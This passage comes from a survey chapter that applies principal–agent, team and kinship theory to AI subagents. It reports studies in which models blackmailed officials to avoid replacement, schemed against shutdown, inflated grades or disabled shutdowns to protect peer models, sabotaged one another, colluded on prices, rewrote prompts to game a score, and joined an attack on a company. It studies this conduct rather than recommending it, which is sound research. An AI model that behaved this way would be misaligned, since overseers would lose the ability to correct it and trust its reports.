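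But Holmström and Milgrom's remedy, a flat wage, doesn't carry over to AI agents. It works because people do some work without a bonus and divide it sensibly when no task pays extra. If a system simply maximizes a score and its designer halves that score, the system behaves as before, because the same option still scores highest. If the designer removes the score, the system's behavior depends on whatever else its training and prompt have given it.

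The two problems also differ because Holmström and Milgrom's delegate shifts effort among tasks the principal already knows about, whereas reward hacking often involves something nobody listed as a task, such as editing the file that holds the score.

### What the contract leaves out

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019) compares the goal a designer gives an AI system to an incomplete contract. Real contracts have gaps because nobody can foresee every situation, writing more clauses costs money, and courts can't verify some of the things that matter to the parties. In one example, a designer rewards a robot for carrying boxes across a room with a vase in its path. The reward doesn't account for the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human mover's contract probably wouldn't mention vases either, but the mover would walk around it.

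Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute the difference to the law, customs and shared expectations that fill the gaps in a human contract. They argue that AI systems will need some equivalent, since no designer can write a reward that covers every situation. Language models have since learned a good deal about such expectations from human writing. A subagent that knows what a consultant's report normally contains may fill some gaps in its prompt without being rewarded for it.

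Agency law is one body of rules for filling gaps in instructions. It governs people who act on someone else's behalf, such as lawyers and company directors. Kolt uses it to examine an AI agent whose user tells it to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open which platform to use, whom to sell to and how to advertise. Under the common law, as summarized in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, human representatives must reasonably infer what their principal wants and sometimes must ask. They must also act loyally, so they may not profit personally from the principal's transactions or use the principal's confidential information for their own ends.

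They must also pass on facts that they know the principal would want. In the bus example, this duty might have prevented the faulty report by leading each subagent to tell the orchestrator which kind of charging it had assumed. Neither would have needed a bonus to do so, but each would have needed to realize that the assumption mattered.

The law also normally lets representatives appoint a subagent only if they reasonably believe that the principal consents, or in an emergency when they can't reach the principal. They are responsible to the principal for what the subagent does, so by this standard the orchestrator would be responsible to the city for the depot estimate. Kolt points out that other questions remain open for AI, such as whether a subagent owes disclosures only to the AI agent that appointed it or also to the human user, who knows even less about the subagent than that agent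 does.

Kolt doubts that the usual ways of enforcing these duties will work on AI agents. Pay and fines rely on self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. Developers could perhaps build it in, but this would create the conflict that agency law is supposed to control. Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem. They are meant to deter disloyalty, which may be why a chief executive harms shareholders, but an AI agent that gives a customer wrong information often can't do the task.

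### Do ordinary subagents have conflicting goals?

Rauba and colleagues are more confident that the economic theory applies. They argue that a supervising AI agent faces a principal–agent problem if its subagents have private information and goals that conflict with its own.

A subagent can have private information for three reasons. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a supervisor can't read everything its subagents have read. The weights that determine a subagent's behavior are too complicated for anyone to interpret. And a subagent may reveal only part of the reasoning behind its answer, or none of it.

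The limit on context is the most convincing of the three. A designer can save everything the subagents read, but an orchestrator that read all of it would have to redo most of the work. Rauba and colleagues make this point in response to the objection that better technology will let supervisors see everything. They argue that there would be little reason to delegate if observing took no effort.

The weights fit the theory less well. A dishonest car seller has an advantage because he knows about faults that the buyer doesn't. A subagent can't read its own weights any better than the orchestrator can, and in the bus example the two may be copies of one model. The subagent therefore has no private knowledge of the weights to exploit.

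A model's reasoning is partly observable. Many systems can record the text that a model writes before it answers. Rauba and colleagues accept this but note that this text may not reflect the real reasons for an answer, and that future models may do more of their reasoning in numbers instead of words.

The case that AI agents' goals conflict with their principals' is weaker. Rauba and colleagues rely mainly on tests of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers or users didn't give it. One of their main sources is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues put models into simulated companies. When harmful behavior was the only way to avoid being replaced or to reach their goals, models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets to competitors. Rauba and colleagues interpret this to mean that a model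 avoids harmful behavior only if it faces neither a goal conflict nor a threat.

An ordinary subagent usually faces neither. Nobody threatens to replace the depot subagent if the cables turn out to be expensive, and its prompt gives it no goal apart from the estimate. These experiments matter a great deal for safety because they show that models can behave like disloyal delegates under pressure, but they don't show that subagents in a routine task have competing goals. Kolt judges the evidence that current AI agents pursue self-interest to be limited, though growing.

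The cost subagent also lacks the prospector's reason to avoid effort. Hard work tires him, so he gains by doing less of it. If the subagent reads ten documents instead of forty, the user saves money on tokens and the subagent gains nothing. A designer can create a conflict by telling the subagent to keep its token use low or by subtracting tokens from its score, because careful reading then counts against it. Training could also create one, if a model learned to produce answers that look thorough because those earned the most reward.

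A conflict of interest is easier to find in the company behind an AI agent than in the agent itself. Kolt notes that for-profit companies develop the most advanced AI agents, so an agent with no interests of its own may still serve its developer before its user. The company that switches to a cheaper model is a delegate in the full economic sense, because it has costs, wants money and can hide what it does.

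Rauba and colleagues also claim that private information does no harm if the parties' goals agree and everyone reports truthfully. The bus report is a counterexample. Its subagents were honest and wanted the same result, but they still had a team problem.

### Hanson's objection to AI risk scenarios

If some AI systems do have goals of their own, the size of the agency loss matters. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a scenario in which people train AI systems on measures that only approximate what they want, and some systems learn to seek influence, until those systems have more control over the future than humans do. The economist Robin Hanson took this to mean that the AI systems would collect enormous rents. He thought decades of work by economists on agency problems counted against the scenario, because they usually find modest ones.

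Christiano answered that ordinary rents would be enough. Humans could become richer in absolute terms while AI systems saved their earnings and gained a growing share of influence, which they might later use in a conflict. Principal–agent theory can't settle whether that would happen, because it gives the size of an agent's rent, 30 in the prospector's case, but doesn't cover what the agent later does with it.

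An AI system may also cause a sudden accident by finding a harmful way to reach its goal that its designers never thought of. Most principal–agent models rule this out by assuming that the principal knows every action open to the delegate. Suppose the prospector can also make a failed search look like a success, at no cost, and the owner doesn't know it. With the bonus of 90, he takes it easy and always collects. The mine still yields 1,000 on average, so the owner keeps 910, less than she would have had without a bonus. If faking a success also flooded the mine, she could lose far more.

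According to the microeconomist Daniel Garrett, economists may have paid such cases little attention because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumptions. They have also rarely studied principals who are less capable than their delegates, since they typically study a sophisticated firm dealing with a less informed worker or customer. Most of their models also assume that someone can enforce the contract, which may not hold for very powerful AI systems.

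The modest rents in the literature are therefore weak evidence against either scenario. They don't support the scenarios either, because whether an AI system will find an action its designers overlooked is a question about AI, and the economist has to assume the answer when building the model.

### Officials who work anyway

The theory's assumption that delegates prefer to do less isn't always true of people. The political scientists John Brehm and Scott Gates tested it on American public employees, including police officers and social workers, in *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997). Supervisors often can't see these employees work and have limited power to reward or punish them, so the theory predicts widespread shirking. Brehm and Gates found that most of them worked hard most of the time. How much they did depended more on their own attitude to the work and on their colleagues than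 on supervision.

Some of the evidence is self-reported, and employees may exaggerate their own diligence. Still, the result fits the theory's logic without the assumption that effort is unpleasant. A social worker who wants to help families has no reason to avoid doing so. On this view, agencies get good work largely by hiring people who already care about it, and supervision matters less.

Something similar may be true of language models. Developers train them to be helpful before anyone prompts them. This training changes the model itself, whereas a wage only offers a reward to a delegate whose preferences are already fixed. If the training has worked, offering a bonus in the prompt may have little further effect.

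### Promising rewards to language models

Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a table. Each model tried each task 20 times under each of five prompts. The models got 68.6% right when promised $0.50 for every correct answer and 68.1% right when told there was no pay. When told that they were human participants in an experiment, they got 68.6% right with or without the promise.

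Belotti and colleagues conclude that a language model has no level of effort to adjust, since each question sets off a fixed computation. That seems too strong, because many current models can write a longer or shorter chain of reasoning before they answer. The study's design also left limited room for extra effort to raise scores. Average accuracy was already 90% or more on four of the tasks, and the researchers counted any response over 2,048 tokens, including the reasoning, as wrong.

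Writing tasks leave more room for improvement. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models write essays, grant proposal summaries, technical incident reports and translations. They first asked each model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving a number of people of one nationality or another, and used its choices to rank the outcomes. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of further choices on average, so the models' preferences were fairly consistent.

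Each model then did the same writing task twice. One prompt promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome high in that model's ranking if its text won a competition, and the other promised an outcome low in the ranking. Panels of three language models, which didn't know about the promises, judged 8,400 pairs of texts. Excluding ties, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Models promised that winning would save 1,000 lives produced no better work than they did for a competition with no stated prize.

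Asking for more effort did work. When Zhou and Ackerman added a passage stressing the importance of the competition and the need to perform well, the resulting texts won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Length may explain part of this, since the passage made the incident reports about 66 words longer and the judges tended to favor longer texts. But the texts also scored better on several other measures, such as translation fluency. Telling a model that it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped, and the resulting texts won 61.2% of the time.

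Principal–agent theory would suggest nearly the opposite. The appeal improved the work without changing any payoff, and the promise had no detectable effect even though it did change the payoffs. However, the promised outcomes were good causes, and the experiment did not include the most advanced models. In a further comparison, models wrote worse texts when winning would fund something harmful, so they did take the stated consequences into account in some way.

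Promises can also affect which task a model takes on. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) let five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, choose one of two tasks and carry it out. Attaching a promise of $1,000 or a threat of punishment to a task made the models considerably more likely to choose it. Such prompts did not consistently improve their performance on the task, but telling them that the work was pointless reduced their effort and the quality of the result. Nahum and colleagues treat this as evidence of something like motivation, though a model could also take "pointless" as a hint that a short answer will do.

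The theory does much better when the prompt spells out the payoffs of a choice. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studies two agents that must each pick an option, where one of each agent's options is secretly unsafe. Neither agent can find out which of its own options is unsafe, but each can look up the other's unsafe option and post a warning. An agent that looks it up pays a fee and gives up a reward of 0.35 that it could have earned from its own work.

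In the main test, a script played the partner, and the two split a reward of 1.00 if the team succeeded. With a fee of 0.10, helping cost the agent 0.45 in total. This benefited the pair, but the agent came out ahead only if its share was above 0.45. Malenfant varied the fee and the share and collected 3,015 decisions from each model.

GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was just below the break-even point and always helped when it was just above. Nemotron-3 Ultra helped in 0 of 405 decisions just below and 404 of 405 just above. Claude Opus 4.8 also switched near the predicted point, but over the whole test it helped in 46.3% of the decisions where helping left it worse off. Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of such decisions. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had both answered every question about the payoffs correctly, and when giving their reasons, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the partner's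 safety first.

Fable 5's generosity did not carry over to the full game, which had no scripted partner. It looked up the other agent's hazard 55.6% of the time when this was free, but only 5.6% of the time when there was a fee of 0.15. GPT-5.6 Sol still looked it up 98.9% of the time at that fee. Testing a model in one setting may therefore reveal little about how it will treat other agents elsewhere.

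The prompts in these games also assigned points as the goal, so a model that maximized them may have been following instructions. Either way, the result is useful to designers, since it means that a subagent may well ignore its effect on others if its score doesn't account for it.

Malenfant also found a case of reward hacking. Muse Spark 1.1 reviewed its own scored attempts and rewrote its prompt to raise the score. The team's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate at which agents looked up hazards fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In these games, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, so the agents could avoid it without checking. Removing this pattern cut the new prompt's success rate to 12.5%, and reversing it cut the rate to zero. The score had rewarded safe choices but not the checking needed to keep them safe under other conditions, which is close to the problem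 Holmström and Milgrom described.

Training makes delegates respond to contracts more reliably. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) used delegates trained to pick the most profitable response to a contract. A principal that tried 21 ways of sharing the proceeds over 3,000 rounds of mathematics problems ended up close to the share that is best in theory. Training had rewarded these delegates for responding to the contract, which is very different from telling them about $0.50 in a prompt. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* states more generally that a contract is an incentive only if the delegate's way of choosing actions can respond to it.

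### Forecasts for subagents

For the bus task, the theory predicts shirking only if careful work has some disadvantage for the subagent that affects its choices. Suppose the designer scores each subagent on how convincing its summary is and subtracts points for every document it opens. A subagent scored this way should read fewer documents than one that faces no penalty, but present its summary with the same confidence. Without the penalty, a subagent has no reason to skip documents, and any carelessness must have another cause.

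Inspection should partly replace rewards. If the mine owner pays for an inspection that catches an idle prospector half the time, and withholds the bonus when it does, she can offer a bonus of 60 instead of 90. She keeps 1,460 before paying for the inspections, so they are worth up to 20 to her. Likewise, subagents with a score at stake should need less reward for careful work if someone checks a sample of their sources. The effect should grow with the chance of being caught, and there should be no effect if the inspection can't change the score.

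The multitask result implies that scoring a subagent on one visible feature, such as the number of sources, will increase that feature at the expense of others. With a larger reward for citations, the subagent would cite more documents and use less of its context to state which tariff it had assumed, which should make the report worse.

Reputation should also matter. Human delegates often work carefully because they hope for further business, but a subagent that runs once and leaves no record has no future business to lose. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* proposes using this incentive with personal AI agents that serve someone for weeks, by making their memory and standing part of the contract. If the theory is right, these agents should respond more strongly to the prospect of being replaced than single-task subagents do, provided that training has given them some reason to care about continuing.

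## What moves an AI subagent in place of kinship or pay

The depot subagent in the bus example produces an estimate without being paid or leaving descendants. It does so because training gave its model a general tendency to follow instructions, and because the orchestrator asked for an estimate in the prompt. The orchestrator wrote that prompt just before the run began, possibly months after the developer finished training the model.

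### Training reward and wages

Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of text in a huge collection of human writing. In later stages, the model produces answers, and people, other models or automatic tests score them. A program uses these scores to adjust the model's weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Researchers call the score a reward, but the model doesn't receive it as an employee receives wages.

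Training a model is more like breeding dogs than paying employees. A breeder who wants calm dogs lets the calmest ones have puppies, and after some generations most of the puppies are calm. The dogs are not calm in order to be allowed to breed, and a model can likewise come out of training helpful without expecting anything in return. The model keeps behaving the same way after training stops scoring it, whereas an employee whose wages stop will soon look for another job.

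This may be why promising $0.50 per correct answer made almost no difference in the experiments by Belotti and colleagues. But a model may also learn during training to look for whatever seems to be scored in a task, and points mentioned in a prompt can then influence it much as pay influences a person. Some of the models in Malenfant's games followed the stated payoffs almost perfectly.

Training resembles natural selection in that both preserve what did well. Natural selection favored cells that helped the other cells in their body. Training favors whatever behavior scores well, and if the scores were based on one assistant's answers to one user, training did not favor helping other copies of the model. A subagent trained this way would probably serve whoever wrote its prompt and treat other subagents as the prompt and the situation suggest.

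There is some evidence that prompts have this much influence. In several well-known tests, models schemed to avoid being shut down. According to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind traced much of this behavior to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the assigned goal. When they removed that language, the risk of scheming fell to almost nothing.

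### Copies with unrelated goals

According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), AI agents differ only in their context, the software around the model and the model itself. A subagent's goal for a run comes from its context, so two copies with identical weights can have unrelated goals.

Hamilton's rule concerns whatever governs the behavior, so for AI agents its relatedness term, r, should measure shared goals rather than shared model weights. This is an inference, and it uses only the rule's arithmetic, because agents are assigned their goals rather than inheriting them.

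The forecast is bleak when the goals exclude one another. Suppose three copies must each rewrite the same program, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. An agent picked at random from the three has a 1/3 chance of having Rust as its goal. The two agents other than the Rust agent have no chance of sharing its goal, so its relatedness to them is

(0 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = −1/2

With r at −1/2, only harming another agent can satisfy rb > c, because b must also be negative. An act that sets the agent back by 1 is worthwhile if it sets another agent back by more than 2, which biologists call spite. If r measured shared weights instead, it would be 1, and the copies should help each other whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses.

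### Three copies and one program

Anthropic set up this situation with several of its own models. In each episode, three instances of one model had to translate the same program into three different programming languages, and at first none of them knew about the others. The researchers watched for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged each other's more aggressively as the conflict went on. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds. An episode ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed to a resolution, while the fourth kind covered episodes that never settled.

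With Mythos 5, 98% of the episodes ended in a truce. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled. In many of the successful episodes, the agents apologized, cleaned up the damage, explained the contradictory instructions and asked a human to step in.

The fighting counts against measuring kinship by shared weights, which predicts that copies will get along, but it doesn't help choose among the other explanations. Measuring kinship by goals predicts conflict, and so does the economic model, because the three delegates had incompatible tasks. The military principle of unity of command also predicts trouble, because the three had no common superior. The experiment can't show whether copies fight less than agents running on different models, because the three agents in each episode always ran on the same model.

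The truces are harder to explain. Every model faced the same contradiction, so a difference in goals can't explain why Mythos 5 and Opus 4.6 behaved differently. The models had different weights, and the difference in behavior most likely came from training. Greater general ability alone doesn't seem to explain the truces, because the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace. Anthropic suspects that it matters whether a model considers how the other agents see the situation and knows when to stop and defer to a human.

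In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to a contest to find which language performed best. In one, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favor Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and gave up the languages they had been instructed to use. Economists can explain a concession that ends a fight that hurts both sides, but human negotiators usually want something in exchange. The losing agents received nothing, and whoever had asked for Go or TypeScript got a program in Rust.

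### Defecting together

Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to each other. In a common version of this game, two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. The agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which ruined their overall scores.

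Kinship measured by weights again gives the wrong prediction, since clones should have cooperated. The economic model can explain the defection more easily. If players know when the game ends, they have no reason to cooperate in the last round, and by the same reasoning none in the round before it. If they don't know, cooperation can be in their interest, because a defector risks retaliation. Anthropic's short account doesn't give the payoffs or the number of rounds, so it is hard to tell how well the standard theory fits.

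Economists who treat the players as independent would not expect them all to turn at the same moment. Shared weights explain the timing better, since copies that read nearly the same history tend to reach the same decision without any loyalty to one another.

Similarity could have led to cooperation instead. In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter argued that players who know they reason identically should cooperate, because whatever one chooses, the others will choose too. In the two-player version, this means both players get 3 points or both get 1. Anthropic's copies did choose alike, but they got the worse outcome. They either did not reason this way or did not act on it.

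### Fixing prices together

In a pricing experiment, Anthropic gave three to eight agents the same wholesale price and told each to maximize its own profit. In the simplest economic model of such a market, known as Bertrand competition, customers buy from the cheapest seller. Each seller therefore gains by slightly undercutting the others, and the price falls until almost no profit is left.

When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

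Economists can explain this if the sellers meet repeatedly. Suppose n sellers agree on a high price and divide a total profit of 1 per round. A seller that undercuts the others takes nearly the whole 1 once, and the price war that follows leaves it with nothing. If it values each round's profit at a fraction δ of the round before, keeping the agreement is better when

(1/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ 1

which means that δ must be at least 1 − 1/n. Three sellers can sustain the agreement if δ is at least 0.67, but eight need 0.875. The theory therefore predicts that collusion becomes harder as the number of sellers grows.

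Sellers that share weights would also be expected to collude if they treated each other as kin, so the experiment doesn't show whether loyalty among copies or the pursuit of future profits keeps prices high. Testing a market where sellers run on different models would help. If loyalty among copies keeps prices high, they should fall in the mixed market. If the sellers are protecting future profits, the mix should matter little, provided that each still expects the others to retaliate against price cuts.

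The prisoner's dilemma is a problem for the loyalty explanation. Undercutting a fellow seller is a form of defection, so loyal copies should have refrained from defecting in both games. An economist could explain the difference by the rules of each game, but without the details this is only a possibility.

### Eighteen branches with one name

In an early version of another experiment, 30 agents running on the same model came online at the same time to build a computer game. Each could choose any name for its branch, a separate line of work on the shared code. Eighteen chose the same name. The chance that two agents drawn at random both chose that name is 35%.

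Explanations based on kinship, pay or orders don't predict that the agents would agree, because the agents had nothing to gain from it and nobody had told them to. The biologist's warning about planting a region with a single variety of wheat fits much better, because agents with the same weights and the same context do the same thing, even when it is inconvenient for all of them.

Anthropic saw the same tendency elsewhere. In a fiction workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. In another run, agents sharing a computing system of limited capacity sent it 2.4 million requests, of which it accepted 117. An economist might have predicted the overload, since people also overload shared resources, but people probably would not all have chosen the same tactic at once, and a few might have waited for a quieter time.

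Anthropic points out that agents outside the laboratory should vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude models. Subagents of one orchestrator often lack this variety. They may start at the same time on the same model with similar prompts, and copies that make the same error are unlikely to catch it in each other's work.

### Following the majority for nothing

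Copies can also become alike by influencing each other. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from immigration policy to cats and dogs. A typical group had 50 agents running on one model. At each step, the program picked an agent, showed it which opinion each of the others supported and asked which it wanted to support. The prompt offered no reward for agreeing, the agents had no memory of earlier steps, and the weights never changed.

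One formula described almost every combination of model and opinions. The probability that an agent supports opinion A is

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here m is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 if everyone supports B to 1 if everyone supports A. The bias h is positive if the model leans toward A, and β is how strongly the model tends to follow the majority. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so P lies between 0 and 1.

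With invented values of 2 for β and 0.2 for the bias h, the agent picks A 69% of the time in an evenly divided group. If 45 of the 50 agents support B, it picks A only 8% of the time, although its own bias hasn't changed. A large group that starts this way will settle with about 94% of its members on B and tend to stay there. With β at 2, a group can get stuck like this only if the bias is smaller than about 0.27, because a stronger bias pulls it back toward A.

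De Marzo and colleagues found that the starting split affected where groups using Google's Gemma 3 27B ended up for some pairs of opinions but not others. Groups that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved toward the first. When 90% started with the second, nearly all of them stayed there. Given renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups moved to renewable energy from every starting split. By the formula, a group could get stuck on the opinion its model disfavors for more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma, about 60% with a Gemini model and about 30% with a GPT model.

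The agents conformed without pay or orders, so neither is necessary for copies to act together. Levin's account fits somewhat better, because the agents were responding to a signal about the state of the whole group. But the signal contained no information about which opinion was right. If the other subagents in the bus example could see that two estimates assumed overnight charging, they might adopt the assumption for that reason alone. De Marzo and colleagues' agents had only a list of names and opinions, so the experiment doesn't show how strong this effect would be in real work, where an agent also has evidence to consult.

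### Why the size of the group matters

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, gave agents a goal measured in points. A program repeatedly picked two agents from a group, and each chose one of two words. Both gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five encounters and had no information about the group as a whole.

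There are 1,365 possible memories of this kind. For each one, the researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each of the two words. They could then simulate thousands of agents without running the model every time, and they checked the simulations against direct runs. Each group used one of four models, which were versions of GPT-4o, Llama, Phi and Qwen.

Game theory predicts that such a group may well agree on a word, but either word would work equally well. The agents' individual preferences did not reliably predict which one the group chose. For one pair of words, a single Llama agent preferred the first, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the second. All four models had nearly the same individual preferences between "her" and "his", yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT and Llama agents settled on "his".

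Larger groups were more predictable. For one pair of words, the same word won in 59.9% of runs with three GPT-4o agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with a hundred and 100% with a thousand. Chance encounters can determine which word wins in a small group, but they average out in a large one, so even a slight tendency in how agents respond to their memories decides the result. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

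Even when subagents share weights, therefore, a designer who has tested one copy, or a group of three, can't assume that a group of 300 will behave the same way. But Flint and colleagues asked the model to predict what "Player 1" would do, and an agent playing for itself might choose differently.

### Do models favor their own copies?

None of these experiments tested whether an agent recognizes a copy as a copy or cares about it. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) told five open-weight models about another deployment with the same weights, context, goal and preferences, running on separate hardware. Fewer than 1% of the answers identified that deployment as the model itself.

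Hao and Ho then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to. One version learned that "I" meant its weights, another its goal, and another the one process running at that moment. The dialogues contained no preferences or intentions. Afterwards, the models considered proposals to shut them down and hand their work to a substitute, or to make an extra copy of them that was useless for the task. The table gives the average percentage of answers across the five models.

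| What the model learned that it is | Calls an identical copy "me" | Accepts an identical copy as a substitute | Accepts an unrelated model as a substitute | Approves an extra copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | Under 1 | 47 | 58 | 15 |
| Its weights | 70 | 74 | 18 | 53 |
| Its goal | 80 | 95 | 52 | 43 |
| The running process | 0 | 11 | 5 | 24 |

Without the extra training, the models accepted an unrelated substitute more often than an identical one, which is the opposite of favoring kin. But they approved 15% of the proposals to copy themselves and none of those to copy an unrelated model, so they showed some preference for their own kind.

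The versions trained to identify with the running process never recognized a copy as themselves, even though their copies, like those of the other versions, had identical weights. What the models had learned about themselves mattered more than whether the weights matched. However, the answers came from multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, and a model that approves of copying itself in such answers may never try to do it.

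A model's sense of what it is can also depend on its context. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) measured how strongly models associated their own names with "me" and with good qualities. The preference for their own names disappeared when the models had no cue to their identity and returned when the researchers told them who they were, although the weights stayed the same.

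Animals also recognize their relatives by cues that can mislead them, as when a reed warbler feeds a cuckoo chick. Warblers evolved to feed the chicks in their nests because those chicks were usually their own, but nothing similar explains why a model would favor its own name. It may do so only because of associations it learned from its training text.

Games with real choices give a less clear picture. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers ten games, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Its 16 models played both their own copies and other models, and most cooperated with other models about as often as with their copies, or less often. Favoritism could explain the lower rates, but so could reciprocity. A cooperative model that returns whatever it receives will cooperate less with a selfish partner, even if it doesn't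 know who the partner is.

### Protecting other models

Some models act to protect other AI systems. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave eight models routine tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown if carried out faithfully. In one task, the model had to grade another model whose work was poor. Although no prompt told them to, all eight sometimes protected the other model, by inflating grades, disabling the shutdown or moving the other model's weights to safety. Kahn reports that one of the eight, Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes refused the task openly and called the shutdown unethical.

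The models protected others far more often when the records described a good working relationship, which suggests that their behavior was not simply loyalty among kin. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted partner in 99.7% of trials. Models also protected uncooperative partners, but less often.

A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, tested the kinship explanation more directly. It kept the history of the relationship the same but replaced the AI partner with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. Across the four models in this comparison, protection of the human and of the AI did not differ significantly, so special loyalty to other AI systems doesn't seem to explain the models' behavior.

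The replication confirmed that protection generally increased with the quality of the relationship, but its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original study's by more than 20 percentage points. The exact figures may depend on details of the setup or on changes to the model.

Economists would look for something the protecting model gains, such as a surviving partner that might return the favor, but the tasks included no promise of this. An organizational theorist might have predicted the result more easily, since managers also tend to be lenient with colleagues they have worked with for years. The models' training text includes a great deal about such managers, and the behavior may come from that text. Potter's co-author Dawn Song told Kahn that the team doesn't know the cause. Its possible explanations include role-playing, patterns in the training text, and safety training that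 taught the models too broad an idea of harm.

Much larger groups of agents can also cooperate without being assigned to. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR (2026) counted about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation but exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in July 2026. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

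### Copying a whole firm

If every worker and manager in a firm were an AI agent, its owner could copy the whole firm. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that people who try to imagine advanced AI think too much about how smart each system will be and overlook the collective advantages of workers that can be copied, merged and improved. He says he is 25% sure that his picture is roughly right.

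Patel credits the writer Gwern Branwen with the idea that AI firms will differ from human ones above all in how well they can evolve. *What will automated firms look like?* (2025), a summary of Patel's narration, gives the argument for this idea. An excellent corporation doesn't clone itself and take over every market, because nobody can duplicate its people together with their skills and judgment. If the workers were AIs, the owner could copy their weights, prompts and saved notes.

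In the earlier example of two firms, employees who hoarded knowledge gained ground inside each firm because newcomers imitated them more often. If owners instead copy whole firms, every member of a firm leaves the same number of copies, so the Price equation's term for selection inside firms is zero. Selection would then act only on differences between firms, and agents that gained at their own firm's expense would no longer spread within it. Suppose the firm with three sharers and one hoarder becomes three firms, while the firm with one sharer and three hoarders remains one. Sharers rise from four of eight employees to ten of sixteen, compared with nine of sixteen when newcomers chose whom to imitate.

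But exact copying produces no new variety. In Alchian's account, people who imitated successful firms sometimes did it badly and discovered something better. Owners of AI firms would have to vary the models, prompts or division of work on purpose, or allow accidental changes. The agents that chose the same branch name suggest that copies of one firm would also share its blind spots.

Copying a firm that advises cities on buses doesn't create a second set of customers, so the copy may have to compete with the original. If each is instructed to maximize its own profit, the two would have identical weights but opposed goals. They might fight, like the agents with the three programming languages, or fix prices, like the sellers.

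Part of Penrose's objection was that firms cannot reproduce, which would no longer hold if whole firms could be copied. If the number of copies doubled every month, one firm would become more than a thousand in ten months, and they would soon compete for computing power and customers.

However, somebody would still have to order the copies and pay for the computers. As long as owners do this for profit, the profit motive explains the growth in numbers, as Penrose said. Her objection that biological analogies leave out human choice would also stand, since the owners could stop and a government could limit them.

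Her objection would be much weaker if AI firms spent their own earnings on copying themselves, without an owner's decision, because they would then multiply much as organisms do. Hao and Ho's results give little reason to expect current models to do this unprompted, since models without extra training rejected most proposals to make a useless copy of themselves. But models trained on 1,200 short dialogues to see themselves as their weights or their goals approved such proposals roughly three times as often, so a developer could create the tendency unintentionally.

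## Organizational theory: shared aims, divided knowledge and layers of management

In most economic models of delegation, the work goes wrong because the two parties want different things. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972) removes that conflict by assuming that every member of a team wants the same result, so nobody needs bonuses or monitoring. The team can still do badly, because each member can act only on what it knows.

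### One payoff, several sets of facts

Each member i of such a team has some information, y_i, and a rule α_i that turns this information into an action. The team's problem is to find the rules that maximize

E[u(α₁(y₁), …, αₙ(yₙ), θ)]

Here u is the shared payoff, θ is the state of the world, and E is the average over the states that might occur. The difficulty is that α₁ can use only y₁. If another member knows something that matters to member 1, someone has to send it.

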